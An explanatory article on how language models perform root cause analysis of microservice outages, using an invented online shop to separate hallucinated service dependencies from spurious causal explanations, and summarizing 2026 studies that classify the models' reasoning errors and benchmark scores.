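# Hallucinated dependencies and spurious causal explanations when language models diagnose production incidents

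## How engineers trace a production failure, and what is asked of a language model

Root cause analysis (RCA) means tracing a failure from its symptoms to the fault that started it. At companies that run online services, engineers do this while customers face slow pages or error messages, and the fault is often several programs away from the one customers use. Many companies now give part of this work to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model reads measurements from the failing service and writes an account of what went wrong. Some accounts include a connection between programs that does not exist, and others blame the outage on an unrelated event.

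### A shop with six services

Most large online services are microservice systems, applications built from many small programs (services) that call one another over a network, meaning that one sends another a request and usually waits for the answer. One customer request may pass through dozens of services, and a fault in one can cause failures in others, as Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*. Their test system, which imitates a railway ticket site, has 50 services.

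The running example is an invented online shop with six services. A customer's click reaches frontend, which calls checkout and recommendations. Checkout calls payment and inventory, and inventory calls stock-db, the database that holds the stock counts. Each service runs on its own machine.

Each of these calls is a service dependency, a real relation through which one service can affect another. Two services on the same machine also depend on each other, even if neither calls the other, because they compete for its processor and disk. This is why the shop's separate machines matter to what follows. A dependency graph maps the services and machines in a system and the dependencies between them.

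One evening, stock-db's disk stalls. Inventory cannot respond until stock-db does, and checkout cannot respond until inventory does, so the customer sees no response from frontend for two seconds. At the same time, a scheduled job that totals the day's receipts raises payment's CPU use from 30% to 95%, but payment still responds as fast as usual.

| Service | Calls | Usual response time | During the stall |
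|---|---|---|---|
| frontend | checkout, recommendations | 115 ms | 2,005 ms |
| recommendations | none | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| checkout | payment, inventory | 65 ms | 1,955 ms |
| payment | none | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| inventory | stock-db | 15 ms | 1,905 ms |
| stock-db | none | 10 ms | 1,900 ms |

(The times assume that each service makes its calls one after another.)

### What the system records about itself

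Engineers see all this only through telemetry, the data that a running system emits about its own behaviour. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of recording tools, divides telemetry into metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are numbers summed or averaged over a period, such as the payment service's processor use. A log is a timestamped message, such as a line from the inventory service recording that a read timed out. A trace records one request's route through the services as a series of timed steps called spans. In the shop, a slow request produces a frontend span of 2,005 ms, which contains a checkout span of 1,955 ms, which in turn contains a payment span of 40 ms and an inventory span of 1,905 ms.

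Each span also carries the identifier of the span that enclosed it, which is enough to reconstruct which service called which. *GALA* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds its dependency graph this way. A graph made only from traces leaves out shared machines, though, because a request doesn't call a disk the way it calls a service.

The nested timings hold a trap for anyone who simply looks for the slowest service, because frontend is always the slowest. What matters is how much of its time a service spent on its own work and how much it spent waiting. Tian and colleagues estimate this by taking a service's average duration, subtracting the average duration of its slowest callee, and multiplying the difference by the number of calls. For one request in the shop, that gives 50 ms for frontend, 50 for checkout, 5 for inventory, 40 for payment and 1,900 for stock-db. (They combine this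 score with two others, one for erratic response times and one for a service's position in the graph.)

The 1,900 ms may include network delay as well as time spent in the database. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in the first edition of Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering*, advises engineers to record the database's response time as measured by both the caller and the database. If inventory measures 1,900 ms for a read while stock-db logs 10 ms for the same read, the delay is in the network between them.

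### From the alert to the repair

An investigation usually starts with an alert, a notification that monitoring software sends to a human. Urgent alerts go to the on-call engineer, who is responsible for responding at that hour. In the shop, the alert concerns frontend because customers notice slow pages, and Google's chapter recommends putting far more effort into catching symptoms than causes. Whether a problem is a symptom or a cause depends on the team looking at it. Slow reads are a symptom to the team that runs stock-db but a cause to the team that runs frontend.

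Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, from the same handbook, sets out the steps that follow. The engineer judges how bad the problem is, examines the telemetry, forms hypotheses, tests them, and repairs the fault. In a major outage, the chapter advises engineers to restore service first and resist the instinct to look for the root cause at once. Restoring service is called mitigation, and it can mean a restart, a rollback to an earlier version, or a shift of traffic to healthy machines. In practice mitigation and diagnosis overlap, because most mitigations rest on a guess about where the fault is. Switching to a standby copy of stock-db would end the shop's outage, but restarting payment would not, and it might also interrupt purchases.

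Engineers diagnose a failure by repeatedly guessing a cause and testing the guess. They can start at one end of the system and examine each service in turn, or split a large system in half and check which half is healthy. Recent changes are good candidates for the cause. The best test has mutually exclusive results, so that any outcome rules out at least one hypothesis. Here the engineer might open a slow trace, follow the longest span down from frontend to stock-db, and then look at the disk metrics. The engineer can also rule out payment, because its span in the same trace is as short as on any other evening.

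Engineers often identify only probable causal factors, according to Google, because proving a cause means reproducing the failure at will, which is hard in a live system. An incident may also have several root causes, which Google defines as defects whose repair gives confidence that the event will not recur in the same way. For example, a disk may have been old and had no alert set on it. Researchers who test language models use a narrower definition. *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which a fully correct answer gives the faulty component, the time the fault began and the reason for it. The component is usually a service, called the root-cause service.

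### Calls, propagation and inferred causes

Engineers and researchers draw several kinds of arrows between services, and a good deal of confusion comes from reading one kind as another.

A call graph shows which services call which. In the shop, frontend calls checkout, checkout calls inventory, and inventory calls stock-db, and the graph is the same on a quiet day as during an outage. A fault propagation path is the route a fault actually took from its origin to the symptom in a single incident. In the shop, it runs from stock-db to inventory to checkout to frontend, against the direction of the calls. Slowness commonly spreads this way because callers wait for responses. A fault can also spread in the direction of the calls, as when a caller overwhelms its callee with requests, or between services that share a machine but don't call each other.

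The term "upstream" is confusing because it can mean opposite directions. Tian and colleagues use it for a service's callers, while Kim and colleagues write of tracing "upstream" towards the cause, which in the shop means towards the callees.

To infer a causal graph from statistics, a program takes the metrics of all the services over time, works out which of them appear to influence which, and draws arrows between them. These arrows are estimated, not observed, and so far the estimates are rather poor. Tian and colleagues, who use such a graph for part of their method, note that the technique often gets the direction of an arrow wrong and cannot distinguish a real anomaly from routine fluctuation. Fang and colleagues cite an evaluation of 21 RCA methods based on causal inference, many of which struggled to beat random selection, especially in large systems.

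*Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) reduces methods that rely on known dependencies to a walk through the dependency graph in search of an abnormal component that depends on nothing abnormal. It notes that large, changing systems often lack a reliable graph. The shop example shows another difficulty, which is that even a perfect graph leaves two suspects. Stock-db fits the description, but so does payment, which has a busy processor and calls no other service. Telling them apart takes a measurement, payment's steady 40 ms.

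### What the model receives and what it returns

The simplest way to use a language model is to have it answer once, from a prepared summary. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) test this arrangement, which they call "Straight-Shot", in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. Ordinary software first reduces the telemetry to a list of anomalies. The list includes metrics that deviate from their mean by more than three standard deviations, calls with unusual response times or status codes, and log messages that are rare or report errors. The model receives this list and a text version of the dependency graph. It returns ranked hypotheses, each with a suspected component, a fault type, a propagation path and a justification.

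A list like that contains only departures from normal, so it would include Payment's processor spike but omit Payment's ordinary response times. The model would have to infer those from the absence of an entry.

Alternatively, the model can work in steps as an agent, choosing queries or commands and reading their results. In the most common pattern, called ReAct, the agent repeats a loop of thought, action and observation, using each observation to inform its next thought. Faced with the slow frontend, it might write that checkout is a likely source of the delay (thought), query the durations of checkout's calls (action), and get back 1,905 ms for inventory and 40 ms for payment (observation). The full record of messages, queries and results is called the agent's trajectory. Riddell and colleagues also try a variant in which the model first writes an investigation plan, then revises it as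 results come in.

What an agent can do depends on its tools. Riddell and colleagues allow only narrow tools, such as listing a component's alerts, fetching its neighbours in the graph, or finding every path between two components. The agent that Kim and colleagues study has much more freedom and splits the work between two models. A controller reasons and gives instructions in plain language, and an executor turns them into Python code, runs the code on the raw telemetry and reports back. The 335 incidents in that benchmark come with 68.5 gigabytes of telemetry, over 523 million lines, which is too much for any model to read in full. A run took about eleven steps on average. An agent working this way can check payment's response times, but only if the controller requests that check.

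Companies already use both the summaries and the loops on live incidents. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe two systems at Google. One intercepts an alert and spends about two minutes querying monitoring data, logs, recent changes and dependency graphs before a human sees it. The other gives the on-call engineer a single credible lead, with steps for verifying it. Google grades its systems from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where software handles the whole incident. At level 1, the software investigates and a person decides and acts. From level 3, the software may act without approval in well-defined situations. In a companion article in *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser write that the investigating agents take in data on the system's layout and dependencies before they form any hypothesis. This is quite a change from the older handbook,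 in which Google said that it avoided "magic" systems for detecting causality and that few of its teams maintained complex dependency hierarchies because the infrastructure kept changing.

### Two ways to be wrong about payment

Suppose the model's report on the shop contains the sentence "Payment reads from stock-db," but payment makes no such call and the two share no machine. This is a hallucinated dependency, one that appears in the model's report but does not exist in the system. *TAMO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dynamic dependence hallucination" for much the same thing, with an emphasis on systems whose calls change over time. The invented link is tempting because it would let one stalled disk explain the processor spike too.

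Now suppose the report reads "Payment slowed checkout." Checkout does call payment, and the spike did happen at the right time. But payment took 40 ms both before and during the stall, so it did not add to checkout's delay. This is a spurious causal explanation, meaning that the evidence does not support the claim that one event caused another, even if the services are connected. Such coincidences are plausible. When Fang and colleagues injected 9,152 faults into their ticket system, a large portion had no effect a user could have noticed, and only 1,430 cases made it into their benchmark.

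The research literature does not always separate the two errors. Riddell and colleagues use the category "spurious causal attribution" for causal claims that lack support in the alerts or in the graph, and both sentences about payment would fall into it. A model can also correctly name stock-db as the cause without a verified path from it to the symptom. *DataTrace* (2026) notes that ungrounded diagnoses of this kind turned up often in one recent benchmark.

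Software can catch a hallucinated dependency by looking it up in the dependency graph, if the graph is complete and up to date. The claim that payment slowed checkout passes the same lookup because the call between the two services exists, so refuting it requires measurements from the incident.

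## Why the same telemetry fits more than one causal story

During the shop's outage, frontend and checkout would have been slow whether the fault was in stock-db or payment, so their slowness shows that something is wrong but not which of the two is at fault. A causal question is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would settle it. It is unidentifiable if two causal stories predict exactly the same data, because more of that data can't separate them. The first alerts of an incident often leave a language model with an unidentifiable question, and it can write an equally fluent account of either story. *STAR* (2026), a paper on repairing diagnostic agents, distinguishes root cause analysis from ordinary reasoning tasks because the correctness of a diagnosis depends on evidence, time and system structure, and plausible text is not enough.

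### Two services on one machine

Suppose the shop's payment and inventory services shared a machine, although each actually has its own. Payment's processor use climbs, and inventory's responses slow down in the same minutes. Payment may be taking processor time that inventory needs. Or the machine may have overheated and slowed its processor, so that payment's ordinary work takes up a larger share of its capacity and inventory also takes longer.

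```
Story A:   payment busy  -->  inventory slow

Story B:   payment busy  <--  overheated machine  -->  inventory slow
```

In story B the machine is a confounder, a common cause of two events that makes one of them look like the cause of the other. If nobody records the machine's temperature or clock speed, both stories predict the same telemetry. Services commonly share machines. In one of the datasets that Wang and colleagues use, a shop's 10 services run as 40 copies on six machines.

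*PORCA* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem formally, using Judea Pearl's causal framework. Each measured quantity is a function of its causes plus noise, written x = f(x) + u, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Most programs that infer these arrows from metrics assume causal sufficiency, meaning that no unmeasured common cause exists. If this is false, a program may draw a false arrow, such as one from payment to inventory. *PORCA* allows a double-headed arrow instead, which represents a hidden cause of both.

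They also describe how data that mixes different conditions can produce false arrows. In the original shop, payment's processor use and stock-db's response time are both low and steady before the outage and high and steady during it. Within either period, the two metrics are unrelated. Pooling the periods makes them correlate almost perfectly, although the receipts job has nothing to do with the disk.

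*Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) tested nine methods of inferring causal graphs as part of the evaluation of 21 diagnostic methods that Fang and colleagues cite. No method did well in all situations, and good results on synthetic data did not reliably carry over to real systems. The paper did not test language models, but a language model that reads the same metrics has no extra information about the hidden machine, so it faces the same ambiguity.

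An intervention can distinguish the two stories. If an engineer pauses payment for a minute, inventory recovers under story A but stays slow under story B. In Pearl's notation, P(inventory slow | payment idle) is the probability that inventory is slow when payment happens to be idle, and P(inventory slow | do(payment idle)) is the probability that inventory is slow when someone makes payment idle. The first probability is low in both stories, but the second is low only in story A.

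Pausing payment also stops the shop from taking money, so engineers can't intervene like this freely. (Researchers who inject faults into a test system know the cause because they made the intervention themselves.) Some interventions are also useless for diagnosis. Moving both services to a new machine with more processors, for example, would end the trouble under either story. It is usually easier to measure something for which the rival stories predict different values, such as the machine's clock speed in this case.

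### Faults that travel against the calls

Slowness usually spreads from a service to its callers. According to *DynaCausal* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a service with a saturated processor can run out of threads to handle new requests, so its callers time out. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) reports that in one test system, a slow Shipping service also shows up as slowness at Checkout and Frontend. Anyone who reads the arrow "checkout calls shipping" as "checkout affects shipping" reverses cause and effect.

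Reversing every arrow doesn't solve the problem either, because faults can also spread in the direction of requests, from the calling service to the one it calls. Zhang and colleagues note that retries can produce a surge of requests and that a halted service can produce a drop. If inventory stalls and checkout sends each request three times because it gets no answer, the telemetry shows a slow inventory service and a flood of requests from checkout. It would show the same thing if a bug in checkout had started the flood and overwhelmed inventory. To tell the two apart, an engineer needs timings fine enough to show whether the slowness or the surge came first.

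*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the recurring errors in language-model agents' failed investigations. In one category, the agent misreads which side of a call a measurement describes and so reverses the fault's direction. Some models make this error more often than others.

### Services that go quiet

A service with no errors in its log may be healthy, but it may also have crashed, lost its connection to the monitoring system, or never recorded errors in the first place. Lu and colleagues' list of recurring errors also includes reading silence as health.

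Gaps in tracing are common even in popular systems that researchers use for testing. *TORAI* (Pham, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under default settings, 4 of 11 services in Online Boutique and 37 of 64 in Train Ticket produce no traces, while Sock Shop has no tracing at all. Real systems develop these gaps because teams keep adding services, some components are closed-source, and an engineer may need hours to add tracing to a single component. Metrics are easier to get because monitoring software can collect them without changes to a service's code.

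Suppose the shop's stock-db did not appear in traces. A slow trace would end at inventory, with about 1,900 ms unexplained. Slow code in inventory, a slow database, or a slow network between them could each cause that delay. A model that has to name a cause could pick inventory because it is the last service in the trace, or it could assume from general knowledge that inventory uses a database, blame that, and be right by luck.

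Software can also treat missing data as a sign that nothing is wrong. When a source of telemetry is missing, TORAI gives it a severity score of zero, which also means no anomaly. This lets TORAI work with whatever data it has, and it performs well in its authors' tests. But a diagnostic model that received only the scores could not tell a service without anomalies from an unmonitored one.

### Loud victims and quiet culprits

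The service with the most abnormal readings is often not the one that caused the incident. Zhang and colleagues describe a case from Online Boutique in which researchers had delayed the checkout service's network traffic. Checkout's response time rose from 0.2 to 4.8 seconds, but its other metrics looked normal. The memory use of the payment and advertising services shifted by roughly ten times the normal amount, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a secondary effect. Two existing diagnostic programs ranked both of those services above checkout as likely causes. The currency service's processor load was high and erratic during the incident, but it was also like that when nothing was wrong, so only a comparison with normal operation would rule that service out.

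That single case was chosen to make a point. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reports broader results. Its diagnostic method scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on processor and memory faults, but only 0.44 on packet loss in Online Boutique. Packet loss, in which the network drops some of the data, disturbs a service only now and then, so the change is small compared with the usual variation in traffic. Most of the competing methods also did worst on packet loss there, which suggests that the signal itself is weak. I expect a language model to struggle with it for the same reason.

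### Clocks too coarse to order events

Causes come before effects, so timing should settle many of these ambiguities, but the data is often too coarse. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) worked with OpenRCA, the benchmark that Kim and colleagues examined. It records metrics every 60 seconds, or about 30 readings for each half-hour incident. Granger causality, a standard statistical test for causes, checks whether one series helps to predict the later values of another. Gopal and Krishnan point out that at this spacing, fast effects appear simultaneous in the test. The stall in the shop reaches frontend in about two seconds, so a minute-by-minute record would usually put the whole chain into one reading.

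Logs and traces have finer timestamps than metrics, but systems record them separately from metrics, so someone has to line them up. If two machines' clocks differ by more than the delay between cause and effect, the combined record can list the effect before the cause.

Gopal and Krishnan also tested a rule in their prompt that told GPT-5.2 to prefer the candidate whose anomaly began earliest. When they deleted only that rule, the number of fully correct answers rose from 11 to 19 out of 78, and the median error in the estimated start time fell from 700 seconds to 34. With the rule in place, 53% of the model's estimated start times lay on the very edge of the half-hour window, compared with 15% without it. Gopal and Krishnan suspect that the first readings in a window were often still abnormal from the previous fault, but they did not test this. The comparison is a single run on one deployment,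 so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Knowledge of other people's systems

The model's training adds to the ambiguity already in the telemetry. Its training text describes many online shops, where payment services usually have a database. "Payment reads from stock-db" would therefore be a reasonable guess about a shop picked at random, but it is false for this shop.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRCA*, found only 10 to 17 types of component in each of three systems at the telecom company China Unicom, though each system had over a thousand services. A general rule such as "a slow database slows its callers" therefore carries over from one system to the next. They had a language model propose causal links between types of component, then adjusted the strength of each link using 563 past fault reports and statistics from public test data. For each new incident, their program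 applies these general links to the services involved, weights them by the live metrics and discards the weak ones.

On 59 real failures, the program ranked the faulty service among its top three suspects 88% of the time. The figure fell to 63% without the live weighting and pruning, and to 79% with them but without any of the fault reports or statistics. So checking general knowledge against the incident mattered more than improving that knowledge. In one incident in a system of 73 services, the general links led from two troubled services to a database's processing time, but the real cause was a surge of transactions at the entry service. The live data removed the misleading link. These results are the best available measurement of what happens when typical patterns stand in for the actual system, although a ranking algorithm, not a language model, made the final diagnosis.

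### Dependencies that change after training

Wang and colleagues give a more specific account, which they call "dynamic dependence hallucination". A language model's knowledge stops at its training, so it gets information about the present system only through text. They argue that text can convey only simple graphs, and they cite earlier work in which language models struggled to reason about complex ones. The chains of calls in a live system also keep changing. The model therefore gives dependencies that contradict the real ones and misdiagnoses the incident.

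This account treats two problems as one, though they need different solutions. If the model's map of the system is outdated, it needs a new one. But a model that reasons badly about graphs would make mistakes even with a perfect, current map. For a company's private system, the model most likely never saw any map, even an outdated one, and has only the generic picture.

The evidence for this account is thin. Wang and colleagues removed signal-processing parts of their system, TAMO, one at a time, but they measured how well it finds and classifies faults, not how many dependencies are invented. They also show one example in which a language model with only raw data does worse than TAMO, but they blame the limited amount of text the model can read at once. Dynamic dependence hallucination therefore remains a hypothesis, whatever TAMO's value as a remedy. Tian and colleagues offer some indirect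 support. In their trials, groups of agents that searched a whole system without using its dependency graph hallucinated and drifted from one hypothesis to another. This suggests that missing structure is a problem, but it isn't specific evidence about change over time.

### Prompts that demand an answer

TAMO prompts the model, as an expert, to identify the root cause, give the type and level of the failure, and propose a repair. The prompt does not include an option to answer that the evidence fits two causes equally well. It also instructs the model to draw on historical failures and industry best practices, which encourages it to fill gaps in the evidence with what is typical.

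Lu and colleagues instruct the agent to end every investigation by naming a root-cause service and drawing a graph of how the fault spread, but they don't require it to have checked the graph's links with a query. An agent that has found four services with problems and verified one connection must still submit a complete graph, so it has to guess the rest. OpenRCA's scoring also encourages guessing. Gopal and Krishnan's system had to answer every case, and a prediction with the wrong number of causes scored zero, so a model that declines to answer does no better than one that guesses wrong.

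These demands seem very likely to produce some false explanations. But all three experiments keep the demand fixed, so they can't show how many. Counting them would require running the same prompt with and without permission to leave the question open.

### How one query overturns a plausible story

Evidence for the correct diagnosis isn't enough to identify it if the same evidence also fits a wrong one. When Gopal and Krishnan audited their system's failures, they found anomalies in the faulty component's metrics in 69 of 70 cases. They then gave the correct answer to a separate agent running on the same model and had it look for a chain of evidence leading to that answer. They warn that a model that knows the answer may construct a chain that the evidence alone would never have singled out. Their audit therefore doesn't show that the telemetry was enough to identify the causes.

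A small calculation shows what a discriminating measurement adds. The numbers are invented for illustration. Return to the original shop, with separate machines, and suppose that exactly one of payment and stock-db is at fault, each with probability 50%. Payment's processor spikes. Such a spike has probability 0.9 if payment is at fault and 0.3 if it isn't, because scheduled jobs cause spikes too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that payment is at fault becomes

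0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75.

At 75%, "payment slowed checkout" looks like a good explanation, and a model that stops here will write it up. Suppose instead that it queries payment's spans and finds them as short as usual. Normal spans have probability 0.05 if payment is at fault and 0.95 if it isn't. The probability becomes

0.05 × 0.75 / (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.25) ≈ 0.14.

| Observation | Probability if payment is at fault | Probability if stock-db is at fault | Payment's probability afterwards |
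|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend is slow | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Payment's processor spikes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Payment's spans are normal | 0.05 | 0.95 | 14% |

The weight of each observation depends on the ratio between the two middle columns. For the slow frontend the ratio is 1, so that observation changes nothing. The spike favours payment by 3 to 1, and the normal spans favour stock-db by 19 to 1. After both observations, someone would still think payment the more likely cause only if they had started out more than 86% sure of it.

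The calculation treats the spike and the spans as separate pieces of evidence, which is reasonable here. Two alerts about the same spike, such as one for processor use and one for processor temperature, should not be counted separately. A model that counted each at 3 to 1 would reach 90% for payment, even though the second alert added no new evidence.

The second query also depends on complete traces. If the tracing software loses many of the slowest requests, the surviving payment spans may look normal even when payment is at fault. If the probability of seeing normal spans when payment is at fault is 0.6 rather than 0.05, the same query result lowers the probability that payment is at fault only from 75% to about 65%.

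## Experiments that classify the models' reasoning errors

A model that wrongly blames payment may have misread a number, skipped the query that would have ruled payment out, or invented a link to stock-db. The final answer is the same in each case, so two studies from early 2026 examined the models' written reasoning and sorted the errors by type.

### Alerts, a map and three ways of working

In January 2026, Riddell and colleagues set out to test language models' reasoning separately from the other skills that diagnosis requires, such as writing code or spotting anomalies in raw data. Ordinary software found the anomalies and turned them into alerts. The researchers built the dependency graph by hand from design documents, deployment files and configuration files, and included shared machines as well as calls between services. A missing or outdated graph therefore can't explain any dependencies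 the models invented in this experiment.

The faults came from two test systems. MicroSS has 24 components, and the researchers used 152 faults of five types. Online Boutique, an imitation shop, has 60 components, and its 148 faults are of 15 types and can occur in a machine, a service or one running copy of a service. Online Boutique is much harder to diagnose, as three random guesses include the right component and fault type only 0.4% of the time, compared with 6% in MicroSS.

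Riddell and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They left out commercial models because they think companies should keep this kind of work in-house for privacy and security. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and range in size from Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to Command R+, with 104 billion.

Each model worked in up to three ways. In Straight-Shot, it received the alerts and the whole graph and answered once. In the ReAct loop, it started with the alerts and a list of the types of components and links in the graph, but had to look up the actual links with six simple tools and give a reason for each lookup. In Plan-and-Execute, it used the same tools but wrote a plan first. DeepSeek-R1 ran only as Straight-Shot because it couldn't call tools. Every run had to end with three ranked hypotheses. There were 48,000 runs in total, including runs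 with different input layouts and runs that left out one kind of alert. Riddell (2026) describes the runs in more detail in a master's thesis, *Grounded or Guessing?*.

### Sixteen kinds of failure

Riddell and colleagues drafted a list of errors by reading 30 outputs and naming what was wrong with each. They then refined the list over seven rounds of 20 more outputs, which a person and a language model labelled in parallel. The final list has 16 types, and this table shows the four most relevant to false causal explanations. The examples from the shop are invented.

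| Failure | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert, metric, log or trace that is not in the data | "Payment logged disk errors." |
| Spurious causal attribution | Claims a cause that neither the alerts nor the graph supports | "Payment reads from stock-db, so the stalled disk made payment's processor spike." |
| Confused provenance | Blames the component that reported a symptom | "Inventory logged a read timeout, so inventory is at fault." |
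| Temporal misordering | Puts the cause after its effect | "The restart at 20:10 caused the slowdown at 20:05." |

Four more types concern a single hypothesis: misreading what a metric means, blaming one copy of a service when nothing sets it apart from the others, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and relying on evidence too weak for the claim. Another four concern the whole run. The model may keep a claim after a tool has contradicted it, treat an imagined tool result as real, speculate at length instead of checking, or repeat itself without making progress. The remaining types are fixing on one hypothesis too early (anchoring), logical fallacies, self-contradiction, and arithmetic mistakes.

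GPT-5 then acted as judge, labelling 3,073 runs, about 100 for each combination of system, model and workflow. It had to quote the sentence behind each label. It was instructed to skip the other checks on a hypothesis once it found fabricated evidence there, so the counts miss any invented links in those hypotheses. It also had to accept "plausible speculation" that was consistent with the graph and the alerts. "Payment slowed checkout" fits the short definition of spurious causal attribution, but it would probably pass under the full instructions because payment has a processor alert and checkout calls payment. The category therefore catches hallucinated dependencies better than it catches coincidences between connected services.

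Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 30 judged runs and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, so 0.92 is very high. But the sample was only 1% of the judged runs, and with 16 types to check, the rarer ones can't have come up often. If the researchers could see the judge's labels as they worked, that would have raised the agreement.

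The judge found an average of 4.6 types of failure per run in Straight-Shot, 4.8 in Plan-and-Execute and 5.1 in ReAct. The most common group consisted of fabricated evidence, spurious causal attribution, temporal misordering and weak evidence. So even with access to a correct map, the models often made causal claims they could not support.

### Real routes from the wrong cause

Riddell and colleagues also scored the final answers, and two of the scores come apart in a striking way. The path score checks whether the propagation path in an answer is a real route through the dependency graph. The hypothesis score checks whether the component and the fault type are both right. These are the results for some of the models on Online Boutique, counting a success anywhere in the top three answers:

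| Model and workflow | Valid path | Right component | Right component and fault type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, ReAct | 73% | 14% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Straight-Shot | 59% | 16% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters), ReAct | 30% | 24% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters), ReAct | 8% | 33% | 8.3% |
| Random guessing | not measured | 5% | 0.4% |

Llama 3.3 gave a valid path for nearly three faults in four but a fully correct hypothesis for about one in sixty. This is possible because the path score measures only whether a route exists, not whether the fault took it or whether anything went wrong at its starting point. In the shop, a route runs from payment through checkout to frontend, so a report that blames payment for the outage would get full marks for its path.

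The small Qwen model found the right component more often than any other model in the table, but nearly all its paths were invalid. On MicroSS, it gave a correct hypothesis for 29% of faults and a valid path for 2%. This is probably because it guessed the links. It used its tools to look at the graph in only 23.4% of its ReAct runs, compared with about 94.5% for the other models. Many of its correct answers must therefore have been ungrounded diagnoses.

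Giving a model more ways to explore the graph improved its paths much more than its diagnoses. On MicroSS, Llama 3.3 gave valid paths for 61% of faults in Straight-Shot, 73% in ReAct and 78% in Plan-and-Execute. Its hypotheses were correct 29%, 31% and 29% of the time, respectively. Checking a model's reports against the graph would therefore remove many invented links, but the reports that pass could still be mostly wrong.

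### Which failures went with wrong answers

Riddell and colleagues compared how often runs with and without a given failure were correct. Four failures stood out: anchoring, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence, and keeping a contradicted claim. Runs with any one of these were correct at least 15 percentage points less often than runs without it, a relative difference of at least 45%. All four are faults in how the model searches, not invented facts or links.

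This result is a little surprising, but the scoring partly explains it. A run counted as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, and as containing a failure if any of the three had it. Many models produced one good hypothesis and added weaker ones to reach three. The added hypotheses received labels such as weak evidence and confused provenance, so those labels appeared more often in correct runs than in incorrect ones. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a false causal claim does when it is the model's main answer. It also shows only a correlation, since a difficult incident can make a model both repeat itself and fail.

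When Riddell and colleagues withheld metrics, most models became worse at finding the faulty component, typically by 7 to 15 points. Without logs, they became worse at naming the type of fault. But withholding traces usually raised scores, by up to 28 points for valid paths and by 6 or 7 for correct hypotheses. The researchers noticed that the models tended to fixate on the calls mentioned in trace alerts and overlook other relations, such as shared machines. The trace alerts were also so numerous that they buried rarer, more useful signals.

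Traces may still be useful for diagnosis. The models received only alerts about unusual calls, which would leave out payment's steady 40 ms, and they already had the graph that engineers would otherwise build from traces.

### Twelve pitfalls on OpenRCA

In February 2026, Kim and colleagues studied agents with far more freedom. They used OpenRCA, which Junjielong Xu and colleagues released in 2025 with 335 incidents from a telecom system, a bank and an online market. Each case includes half an hour of telemetry and a question in plain language. According to *EviRCA* (2026), the agent may have to identify the time, the component, the reason or some combination, and its answer is correct only if every requested item matches. The component and the reason must come from fixed lists, and the time must be within 60 seconds of the correct time.

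OpenRCA also includes an agent, the controller and executor described earlier. In the original tests, this agent answered 11.3% of cases fully correctly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kim and colleagues ran it on all 335 cases with each of five models from 2025, for 1,675 runs. The share of fully correct answers ranged from 3.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 12.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To classify the errors, they had Claude Opus 4.5 read the runs and describe freely what had gone wrong. They merged its descriptions into 12 "pitfalls" and had it go through the runs again with a yes-or-no question for each. The researchers verified every classification themselves, but they don't report how often they disagreed with the model. The seven pitfalls that concern the agent's own reasoning and code were the most common:

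| Pitfall | Share of all runs | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in interpretation | 71.2% | 66.9–79.5% |
| Incomplete exploration | 63.9% | 53.7–73.5% |
| Symptom taken for the cause | 39.9% | 34.2–45.4% |
| Code errors | 27.2% | 1.8–65.5% |
| Reliance on one kind of telemetry | 26.9% | 12.2–39.3% |
| Wrong time window | 23.3% | 14.0–33.9% |
| No cross-check of a finding | 18.6% | 11.9–35.4% |

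"Hallucination in interpretation" means that the controller reads a coherent meaning into the data that the values don't have. In the shop, the executor might report payment's processor at 95% and its response time at 40 ms, and the controller might conclude that payment is overloaded and holding up checkout. The category includes both spurious causal explanations like this one and simple misreadings of a number. The 71.2% is therefore not the rate of hallucinated dependencies, which Kim and colleagues did not count separately.

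An agent mistakes a symptom for the cause when it stops at the first anomaly it finds, for example by blaming the checkout service because it is slow. Incomplete exploration makes this more likely. Agents often examined only CPU metrics and never queried network metrics, even though their prompt listed the candidate components and the types of metrics.

It is hard to tell how much each pitfall contributed to the wrong answers. Over 90% of the runs failed, leaving few successes for comparison, and the paper doesn't report the pitfalls of correct and incorrect runs separately. A misreading that occurs in 71% of runs could be the main reason for failure, or could be common in successful runs too.

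### Better prompts and fuller messages

Kim and colleagues then tried to prevent the errors, first by changing the controller's prompt. They tested two versions with Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 of the bank cases. One required the controller to write an explicit hypothesis for each kind of metric. The other described the common pitfalls, with instructions to avoid them. Neither meaningfully improved diagnosis. With the first prompt, the agent looked at metrics it had previously ignored, such as memory use, but misread them about as often as before. With the second, it acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same errors.

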